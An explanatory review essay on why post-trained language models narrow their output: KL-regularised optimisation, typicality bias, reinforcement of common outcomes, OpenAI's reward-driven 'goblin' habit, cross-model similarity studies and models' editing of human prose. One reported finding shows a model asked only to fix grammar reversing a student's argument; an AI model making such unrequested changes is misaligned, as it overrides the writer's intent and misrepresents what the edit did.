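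When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned with DPO often gave the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient. DPO has the same target as RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the reward equation above to write each comparison in terms of the probabilities the tuned and reference models give the two responses. Z cancels because both responses answer the same prompt.

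Comparisons also don't record how strongly a judge feels. If 45 per cent of judges love a story and the rest find it slightly worse than a bland one, it loses 45 to 55, and at β = 0.1 the best model would write it 12 per cent of the time. The bland story can win even if its average rating would be lower, which supports Stech's argument about divisive prose better than the invented scores do.

Some concentration is useful. Raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the preference data that Slocum and colleagues used. Much of that disagreement may have been random error, and following the majority helps to remove such error. Disagreement about a story is more likely to be a matter of taste, but the training process cannot separate taste from error.

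### Possible responses that never appear

One objection is that the exponential in the formula is never zero, so every response the reference model could give remains possible after tuning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) derives the same optimum for a model trained to produce plausible mistakes in mathematics. It concludes that the model cannot collapse to a deterministic or "low-support" distribution, one that gives few outputs any probability.

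The mathematics is right, but a nonzero probability can be far too small to matter. With an 80 per cent majority and β = 0.1, the less popular response has a probability of about one in a million. Someone would need about 730,000 responses to have an even chance of seeing it at least once. The entropy of the choice falls from 1 bit to about 0.00002 bits.

The objection would also rule out collapse in any language model, whatever its developer did, because these models normally compute their probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero. Responses can concentrate on a few types while every other type remains technically possible. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that as the penalty's weight approaches zero, the model concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward.

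The objection is right that a strong enough penalty can preserve range. At β = 1, the minority in the example would keep its 20 per cent. The effect depends on the reward gap divided by β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

### A preference for familiar text

The formula explains why a model concentrates, but not which text it concentrates on. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) proposes that judges tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, a tendency it calls typicality bias. The paper cites psychological findings that people like things more after repeated exposure, and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

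They measure how typical a response is by its log-probability under the reference model, and write the reward as

$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+\varepsilon$$

Here r<sub>true</sub> is how good the response really is, α is the strength of the bias, and ε depends only on the prompt. In the formula for the best model, the exponential of (α/β) ln π<sub>ref</sub> is π<sub>ref</sub> raised to the power α/β, while ε is the same for every response and disappears into Z. This leaves

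$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good responses, the last factor is constant, so tuning raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. Suppose the reference model produces three equally funny jokes about coffee with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16, so the new probabilities are 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most familiar joke goes from half of the responses to more than three quarters, although it is no funnier than the others.

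This has the same form as lowering the temperature to 1/3, but applies to whole responses instead of single tokens. It also predicts a shift towards whatever the reference model already favoured. If the bias is real, collecting more preference data won't remove it. Skobelev and colleagues accept that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias.

### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, then tested whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating.

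The response with the higher log-probability under the base model won more often than not. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Increasing the difference in log-probability from one standard deviation below its average to one above raised the chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

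Zhang and colleagues fitted α = 0.57 to the average log-probability per token, but α in the formula multiplies the log-probability of the whole response. The fitted value therefore has to be divided by the number of tokens, which gives about 0.003 for a 200-token response. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.03, compared with 6.7 if 0.57 is used without this correction. At β = 0.01 it is 1.29, and for a long story it is closer still to 1. The data therefore support a bias towards familiar text, but not sharpening as strong as in the example with the jokes.

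Part of the measured bias may also be good judgement. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organised, and a base model may assign it a higher probability. Nik Khah and Bahreini ran into this problem when they tried to build pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. They raised the temperature for some stories and relied on the variation between ordinary samples for others. In a blind reading of eight pairs, they preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories contained serious breaks in logic, such as a clock that is a neon display in one sentence and a metal ball in the next.

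Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The base models gave the preferred response a higher probability 54 to 62 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to human annotators, but GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets. Most of the datasets also lacked separate correctness ratings, so they couldn't hold correctness constant in this test.

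Models now supply many of the judgements used in training, so if post-training made them favour predictable text, that bias could reinforce itself. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested for this bias in two families of 7-billion-parameter models. They had the model from each stage of training judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. When they asked which story was better, the trained judges' preference for the more predictable one exceeded the base model's by less than one percentage point. The data can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

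Training did make one family's judges favour longer stories more strongly. No trained judge reliably preferred a story to a copy with its words in random order when asked which was more creative. One chose the scrambled copy 87 per cent of the time, so using it to reward creativity would train a model to write nonsense.

Text can also be familiar because it resembles a particular model's output. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether a reward model's scores correlate with how much more probable a response is under one language model than under a panel of them. It finds such correlations for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, whose output is common in preference data, and suggests that reward models trained on that data may favour a recognisable model style over quality. Such a bias would narrow a model's writing towards the habits of other models, which may be far from typical of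 human prose.

### When good responses earn equal rewards

If differences in reward were the only cause of narrowing, a model's responses should stay varied when all good responses earn the same reward. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers meets this condition, since it gives a reward of 1 for any correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target is often narrow even then. When two correct answers earn equal rewards, the exponential in the odds formula is 1, so the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model. If one was a thousand times as likely as the other before training, it still is afterwards, whatever the value of β.

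When the rewards differ, β decides whether the better response can overtake the more familiar one. The two are equally likely when

$$\beta=\frac{r(b)-r(a)}{\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}$$

In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, a familiar option had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one a reward of 1, with reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. Under the formula, the two options are equally likely at β = 0.13, and the trained model switched from favoring the familiar option at 0.15 to favoring the rarer one at 0.10. Further from the balance point, one option soon dominates. With β = 0.001, a value the researchers describe as common, a reward difference of only 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward option by more than 10<sup>43</sup>.

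*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al.) shows that either direction of the KL divergence can give a wide or a narrow optimum, depending mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. Some researchers had blamed the narrowing on the direction, because swapping the two models in the penalty was supposed to spread probability more widely. The paper's ICLR 2026 abstract concludes that the objective causes the collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used", so a better optimiser would only reach the narrow target more reliably.

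"Designed to mode collapse" is too strong a description of the case where all good stories earn the same reward, though. The formula would then keep the reference model's own mix of good stories and remove the bad ones, which would reduce the range only if the bad stories had supplied it. GX-Chen and colleagues count keeping the original odds as a failure because they want every high-reward response to have a high probability, and they propose a change to the rewards that evens out the reference model's preferences.

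Their experiment with equal rewards is also more puzzling than they suggest. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Under ordinary training, across several values of β and random seeds, all but one run ended up outputting only one of the numbers. Most settled on 1, which the original model was more likely to output, so at least one presumably settled on 2. The formula gives every run at a given β the same target, with the original odds between the two numbers, so it can't explain why a run would reverse those odds.

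### How common answers get more practice

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) offers an explanation that fits those runs better. The paper studies how probabilities change when a model is trained to maximise its average reward, or expected return. The model trains on its own samples, so an outcome it produces more often receives more updates.

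Let p<sub>i</sub> be the current probability of outcome i, and let its advantage a<sub>i</sub> be its reward minus the model's current average reward. For a model that has one adjustable score per outcome and follows the gradient in very small steps, they prove that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

Suppose a model writes one good ending 30 per cent of the time, another good ending 20 per cent of the time, and unusable text otherwise. If the reward is 1 for a good ending and 0 for unusable text, the average reward is 0.5 and each good ending has an advantage of 0.5. The terms on the right, probability times advantage, are then 0.15 for the more common ending and 0.10 for the other. The more common ending gets the larger update, so its lead grows and its next update is larger still.

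The collapse that Sinha and colleagues call inevitable slows down as the unusable text disappears, because the average reward approaches 1 and both advantages shrink towards zero. In the equation, the ratio between the two equally good endings grows from 3:2 to nearly 5:1 by the time only 1 per cent of the text is unusable. That is a large change, but the rarer ending still appears in about one response in six. The result also depends on the algorithm, although Sinha and colleagues claim that it doesn't. Under natural gradient ascent, another standard method, the log-ratio changes only with the difference in reward, so the ratio would stay at 3:2.

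In their own test, an agent moved through a grid to one of two exits with the same reward. Exit A could be reached by 35 paths and exit B by only 7, so an agent that chose each path equally often would reach A 83 per cent of the time. An agent trained with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each attempt against others in the same group, found both exits early on but then went to A almost every time, even with a bonus for entropy.

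The different ways to word a story are something like paths too. A plot about a reconciliation may have far more acceptable wordings than one about a cat in a concert hall, so a model will generate it more often in training even if readers like both equally. Sinha and colleagues didn't test this on prose. Their other experiments used logic puzzles and molecules, where a program can check whether two outcomes are the same.

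On their account, a KL penalty only opposes the drift and needs careful tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues describe where training would end if it ran to the optimum, while Sinha and colleagues describe how the model changes along the way. When rewards are equal, the two accounts agree less than they seem to, because the optimum with a penalty keeps the reference model's odds while the updates push the model away from them. With a small β, the pull back towards those odds is weak, and a developer may stop training long before it has any effect.

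### Evidence that would separate the causes

All of these causes could operate in the same model, but they predict different winners.

| Proposed cause | Responses that gain | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Large reward gaps relative to β | Those that judges favour, even if the reference model seldom wrote them | Train on the same judgements with several values of β |
| Typicality bias | The most familiar of several equally good responses | Remove the part of the reward that follows base-model probability, then train again |
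| More practice for common outcomes | Good responses that were ahead early in training | Repeat the training with different random seeds |
| Narrow example data | Those that resemble the examples | Broaden the examples and keep the method the same |

Nobody has run all four tests on one model that writes fiction. The stage-by-stage measurements by Nik Khah and Bahreini come closest to separating typicality bias from the other explanations. When a base model from the other family scored the stories, nearly all of the increase in predictability came with SFT, and DPO, the preference-tuning stage, slightly reversed it in both families. If judges' preference for familiar text were the main cause, stories should have become more predictable during preference tuning.

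Yet the stories written after DPO were more predictable to each family's own final model than those written after SFT. Preference tuning thus seems to have moved the models towards a style of their own, without making their stories more predictable to a model from outside the family. That fits a reward that favours an unusual style better than one that favours typical text. The evidence comes from ten prompts and two families of small models, so other models may behave differently.

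The formula for the optimum also overstates how much narrowing happens in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on real users' requests with two standard algorithms. The average number of distinct kinds of response to a creative question fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one and 3.88 with the other, well within the margin of error. Semantic distance between responses fell by about an eighth. Olmo 3's final stage of reinforcement learning also barely changed the model's range, even though it had no KL penalty, but Karouzos and colleagues point out that the Think model had little range left by then.

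Most of Olmo 3's loss of diversity came earlier, when SFT trained one of its models to imitate narrow data from two teacher models. SFT involves no reward, so neither the formula for the optimum nor Sinha and colleagues' equation applies to it. But the teachers were post-trained models, so SFT can still pass on habits they learned from rewards.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes one habit that seems to have spread in this way. The company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company didn't find this alarming until GPT-5.4, when the creatures became much more common.

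ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". Its instructions described a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

The instructions could explain part of the difference, since a playful writer might well mention a goblin. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher, but the gap needn't be large if β is small. At β = 0.01, a gap of 0.05 multiplies the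 odds by 148.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words such as "goblin" became more common in training samples with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions. The model had apparently learned to use these words more generally, not only when asked to be nerdy.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses contain the word "goblin". The model then uses the word more often, and developers reuse some of its responses as examples for SFT, which makes the model even more likely to use it. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The model had also developed a habit of mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most of its uses of "frog" were legitimate.

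Typicality bias is unlikely to have caused this habit, because goblins rarely appear in ordinary explanations. Training with a reward that favored this improbable word turned it into a cliché. So post-training can make a model both more repetitive and less like typical human writing. However, this case concerns only a few words, and OpenAI didn't measure whether the responses became more alike in other ways.

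OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. That could be due to the reused examples, the reward, or both, and OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that tests them separately. OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

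## House style: how models resemble themselves and one another

OpenAI's goblins were part of a house style, meaning the recurring words, constructions and layouts by which readers can recognise a model's prose. Complaints about house style often combine two claims, that a model always sounds like itself and that all models sound alike. Either could be true without the other. Ten models might each have a rigid but distinct style, like ten newspaper columnists. Or they might all write so similarly that nobody could tell which model wrote a given page, and a writer tired of one would gain nothing by switching to another.

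### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that models sound alike. They gathered about 26,000 open-ended requests people had typed into a chatbot and tested more than 70 models on 100 of these. The paper covers 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each of the 100 requests 50 times at a temperature of 1, though sampling excluded the least probable tokens, which together held about a tenth of the probability at each step.

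The researchers compared responses by embedding similarity, which is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses by two different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Responses to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

Some of the overlap was verbatim. When asked to describe some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, but both models come from one company, so the match is weak evidence of convergence between companies. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models answered that time is a river. Jiang and colleagues also describe a smaller cluster in which time is a weaver.

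*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects to the comparison with unrelated requests. Two answers to the same request share a topic, some vocabulary and usually a format, so they will score well above 0.2 even if their ideas have nothing in common. Jiang and colleagues themselves call the low figure a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

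To find a fairer baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues took responses from 43 of the original models and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering program did. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61 per cent of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but a good part of the similarity comes from answering the same question. The least similar pairs of models score 0.71, about the same as responses with different ideas.

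Weaving metaphors were also much rarer than the original description suggests. Of the 43 models' responses, 90 per cent mentioned a river and 3 per cent mentioned anything to do with weaving. For 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, 81 per cent of responses mentioned a river. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as one dominant metaphor with a long tail of others. That is accurate, but the tail is weak evidence of variety, because many of the rare metaphors came from responses that offered several. Among the 617 responses that used only one metaphor, the variety was equivalent to 1.86 equally common metaphors.

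They point out that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Nobody knows whether 90 per cent is more than people would produce, because Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for three requests, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received.

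### Whether the models are converging

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend in similarity among 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model responded once to each of Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests and took the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that involves naming unexpected uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer. The researchers sorted the models into nine periods by release date and measured the embedding distance (1 minus the similarity) between responses from different companies' models in the same period.

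On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the chat requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The slope was negative in all 1,000 reruns that varied which model represented each family, so the direction of the trend doesn't depend on a few unusual models.

What the trend means is less clear, because the distance between two models includes the variation within each one. For embeddings of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared distance between the vectors. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average embeddings of two models' responses to a request, and $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the average distances between two responses by the same model, then

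$$D_{AB}=\tfrac12\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2+\tfrac12\,(D_A+D_B)$$

Two models can therefore move closer on this measure just because each has become more repetitive, even if their typical answers stay as different as before. Patel and colleagues drew one response per model, so they couldn't separate the two effects. The small decline on the chat requests might be due entirely to each model repeating itself more.

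### Twenty-five measures instead of one

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured both kinds of distance and also examined whether embeddings match readers' sense of similarity. Eight people rated 90 pairs of responses from Jiang and colleagues' data, first for overall similarity and then for meaning and form, with three ratings for every pair. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

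Across all the pairs, embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. Matching the responses sentence by sentence did better, at 0.61. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.14 with the ratings of form, which is not significantly different from zero. With a sample of 90 pairs, the true correlation could still be around 0.3, and the researchers had edited some pairs to change the form while keeping the meaning, which would weaken any correlation. Still, whether both responses used lists predicted the form ratings far better, at 0.59. Form also affected overall similarity when meaning was held constant, though meaning mattered more.

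Embeddings are thus poorly suited to studying house style, which is mostly a matter of form. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, responses to different requests had an average similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models, so the embeddings barely captured any recognisable styles the models had.

Qiu and colleagues therefore used 25 measures, covering content, vocabulary, grammar, layout and presentation. They ran 18 models on 279 of the chat requests, after removing instructions about style or format, and kept at least 30 responses per model for each request. For every measure they calculated the average distance between two responses by the same model, between two by different models, and between random pairs from the whole collection. They combined the three into a normalised score:

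$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{different}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{same}}}$$

Two responses by one model to the same request disagreed about whether to use headings 8.0 per cent of the time. The figure was 40.4 per cent for different models and 50.7 per cent for random pairs. N is the gap between the random and different-model figures (10.3 points) divided by the gap between the random and same-model figures (42.7 points), or about 0.24. A score of 1 would mean that another model's response is as close as a second response by the same model, and a score of 0 that it is no closer than a random one.

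| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole response | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared runs of words | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 21.57 | 38.18 | 46.46 | 0.332 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Stock opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
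| Stock closing | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words, and that each has its own way of starting, ending and laying out a response. The raw distances support this, especially for headings and openings, where responses by different models are about five times as far apart as two responses by the same model.

N is a less reliable guide. Responses by different models are 1.74 times as far apart as responses by the same model when measured by embeddings, and 1.77 times when measured by variety of vocabulary, yet N is 0.905 for embeddings and 0.332 for vocabulary. The scores differ because random pairs of responses usually answer different requests, which makes their embeddings very far apart but affects their vocabulary much less. N therefore has part of the problem that Schaeffer and colleagues found in the original comparison.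 Qiu and colleagues advise using it only to rank measures, but even the ranking favours measures that depend most on the topic.

The formula above matters a lot for the embedding row. Of the 0.176 distance between models, 0.101 is variation within each model and only 0.075 is a difference between their average responses.

Fifteen of the 18 models came from five open-weight families, with one release per family in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Between the 2024 and 2026 releases, the distance between responses by the same model changed significantly on 22 measures, and the responses became more similar on 17 of them. The distance between models also changed significantly on 21 measures, and the models became less similar on 14 of those.

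Embedding distance between models fell by 10 per cent, which agrees with the trend Patel and colleagues found. But when Qiu and colleagues compared content sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6 per cent. The difference in stock openings grew by 85 per cent, in closings by 169 per cent and in vocabulary variety by 78 per cent.

Readers may not have noticed much of this divergence. Openings, closings and vocabulary correlated only weakly with the raters' judgements of form. The use of lists predicted those judgements best, and the distance between models on that feature fell by 40 per cent. The models in the series are also fairly small, and their sizes changed from year to year. A few families with unusual habits could move an average over five families.

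The researchers also followed two post-training pipelines, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Differences in headings, openings and closings became pronounced during SFT and grew in later stages. Meanwhile, the embedding distance between the two models fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after preference tuning and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Both pipelines come from the same institute, so some of the convergence in content may reflect shared data. Still, the results suggest that a single round of training can make two models more similar in content while making their presentation more different.

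### What the models' stories share

Any claim that models have a common style needs a comparison with human writing. *StoryScope* makes this comparison for fiction. The researchers took 10,272 short stories from published books, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Nearly every prompt had six stories, the original and five generated versions, and the stories averaged almost 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written some of the stories, then answered 304 questions about each story's plot, characters, timeline and style.

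| Feature | Models' stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The text names emotions directly | 8% | 29% |
| Smells feature in the imagery | 82% | 57% |
| The ending turns on understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| The story names specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |
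| The narrator addresses the reader | 7% | 28% |

Several of these habits look like creative-writing advice applied without judgement. Models describe a tightening chest and dimming lamplight instead of writing "she felt afraid", as a teacher might advise, but then have the narrator state the moral anyway.

The models were closer to one another than to the human writers in the space of narrative features. The average distance between the centre of the human stories and the centre of a model's stories was 1.6 times the average distance between two models' centres. Even the model closest to the human centre was further from it than any two models were from each other. Removing clichés and purple prose from 278 of Gemini's stories hardly reduced how well a classifier using only narrative features could tell them from human stories.

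The features are biased towards a large gap, because a model proposed them after looking for differences between stories from the six sources. The human stories also varied more, by 22 per cent on one measure, but they came from many authors, while each model counts as one. A fair test of range would compare a model with a single prolific writer.

Although the models shared a common style, each was easy to identify. A classifier that read at most 512 tokens of a story identified its source correctly 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent by chance. Using narrative features alone, accuracy was 68 per cent. Claude's stories escalated least and tended to have quiet endings and epilogues. Gossip drove the plot in 64 per cent of GPT's stories, compared with 44 to 55 per cent for the other sources, and 88 per cent of Gemini's settings were bleak and oppressive. Kimi had the fewest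 peculiarities and was the hardest to recognise from its plots.

For fiction, both claims about house style are true in a limited sense. The models are similar to one another compared with people, but a program can still tell them apart with almost no errors.

### Rare phrases that keep coming back

The shared features aren't all bland ones. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* covers nine recent large models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, and five smaller open ones. The researchers collected casual conversations, coding sessions and school essays, and counted features that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading:

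- pairs of adjacent words that never occur in a large reference corpus
- nouns used as verbs, as in "calendar it"
- things that do what only people or animals normally do, as in "this asymmetry bites"
- stacks of three or more nouns, such as "horror movie soundtrack generator"
- relative clauses without "that", as in "the job you hate"
- long distances between words that belong together grammatically

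The human baseline for the essays was 2,934 high-scoring essays by American students aged roughly 11 to 18 on the same assignments. All nine large models used rare word sequences more often than the students did, and more often gave non-living subjects verbs that normally describe living things. Some of the difference may be between adult and teenage registers, since the models weren't asked to write like students.

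A second comparison avoids this problem. The researchers translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but makes the wording more usual. If a feature becomes rarer, the model had chosen it over a plainer alternative. Rare word pairs became less common for almost all the large models. The small Llama models' prose changed little, so translation doesn't have this effect on every text. Within the Olmo family, the effects were larger in the instruct model than in the base model, and largest in the reasoning model.

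The researchers attribute this to training for mathematics and code. To test whether pressure to use fewer tokens could cause it, they trained a small model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Several phrasings counted as correct, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote", but each token reduced the reward slightly. Without a KL penalty, even the smallest reduction per token made the model omit the optional "that" more than 98 per cent of the time. People use both forms, depending on context. The habit also spread to related constructions outside the training, such as "sure the door was locked", but mostly not to unrelated ones.

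With neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty, the preference for the short form ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the random seed. Sinha and colleagues' account of equal rewards predicts this kind of arbitrary lock-in. A developer could end up with a model that has a strong mannerism no reward had encouraged. The experiment used a model of 1.5 billion parameters and a very artificial task, so it shows only a possible cause of the dense style in large models.

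Like the goblins, this dense prose can be improbable by human standards and still be uniform. In one coding session, Claude Opus 5 described tests as "verified red against the original" four times. The phrase contains a pair of words absent from the reference text, and a reader might find it fresh the first time, but by the fourth it is a tic. A measure of surprisal based on human text would still score it as surprising each time, because the repetition makes it predictable only to someone who knows the model.

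The dense style is not a fixed property of large models either. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026 and the newest model in any of these studies, scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, eight of them by a clear margin. The researchers could not tell what Anthropic had changed.

### When models edit human writing

Models' stylistic habits also appear in other people's prose when models edit it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) used 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rephrased the texts or corrected their grammar, and the study compared how much the texts varied on a combined score for writing complexity.

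According to the paper's summary, variance fell by 21 to 50 per cent, which is equivalent to a fall of 11 to 29 per cent in standard deviation. The main results include 12 combinations of model, task and type of text. Variance fell in 11 of them and rose by 23 per cent in the other, when Llama corrected the grammar of abstracts. Editing with these models, all of them now old, therefore usually made texts more alike, but not always.

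Editing also weakened clues about the writer. Programs trained to guess authors' age, politics or personality from their original texts did worse on the edited versions, by about 6 points on average on a 100-point scale. Their errors were skewed, for example towards older authors and towards Democrats. However, the researchers didn't retrain the programs on edited text, so some clues may have survived in a form the programs hadn't been trained to recognize.

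Reddit stories, scientific abstracts and local news articles varied less in writing complexity after ChatGPT's release. But the variation among abstracts was already falling, and the amount of AI text in the news articles didn't predict the decline there.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, compared models' edits with the writers' own revisions. In 2021, 86 university students each wrote an essay about self-driving cars, received an expert's comments and revised it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to fixing only the grammar.

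The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions in embedding space, while the models' revisions moved them further and in much the same direction, into a region where no student's essay had been. This held for minimal edits and even for grammar corrections. The evidence would be weak by itself, because it comes from a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings, and the same kind of projection made the time metaphors look like two clusters. But word counts support it. When told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 per cent. The students changed the share of any part of speech by less than about 5 per cent.

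Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models' edits were more uniform without the expert's comments, even though the comments could have encouraged larger changes than a grammar check needs. The edits could also change an essay's argument. One student argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion.

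In a separate trial, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o-mini. Those who had it write much of the text rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with the result. Their essays formed a tight cluster, while the control group's were widely scattered.

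Another 28 people with access to the model used it little, or only for information and advice. Their essays were about as varied as the control group's, and they felt as strongly that the voice was their own. This is encouraging for writers who want help without a house style, but the participants chose how much to use the model, so those who already had something particular to say may have been less inclined to let it write for them.

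## Attractor states: what happens when a model builds on its own output

The third premise of the argument is that generated text becomes context for what follows, so patterns reinforce themselves. Language models do use their own output as context, but whether a pattern reinforces itself depends on which pattern it is and how easily the model can leave it.

### Attractors and absorbing states

In mathematics, some processes apply a rule to its own result over and over. An attractor is a pattern that such a process moves towards from many starting points and then tends to stay in. The simplest kind is a fixed point, which the rule leaves unchanged. If you type any number into a calculator and keep pressing the cosine key (in radians), you end up at about 0.739. In a limit cycle, the process keeps cycling through a few states. An absorbing state is one that a random process can enter but never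 leave.

Bricknell (2026), in *mapping llm attractor states*, describes attractors as stable patterns that "resist perturbation up to a point". A frequent output isn't necessarily an attractor. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 often gave 97 when asked for a random number, but each request was separate, so no answer influenced the next. To find an attractor, researchers have to feed the model's output back in and try several starting points. Ideally, they also disturb the process and see whether it returns to the same pattern.

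The term "attractor" is a little loose for language models. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, warn that attractors in such large random systems are generally neither well defined nor directly observable. A model that samples at a positive temperature can eventually leave almost any pattern, so the useful question is how often it does.

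Suppose every sentence is either distinctive or stock. After a distinctive sentence, the next one is stock with probability *a* = 0.05. After a stock sentence, the next one is distinctive with probability *b* = 0.01. In the long run the moves in the two directions must balance, so the share of stock sentences is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}=\frac{0.05}{0.06}\approx 83\%$$

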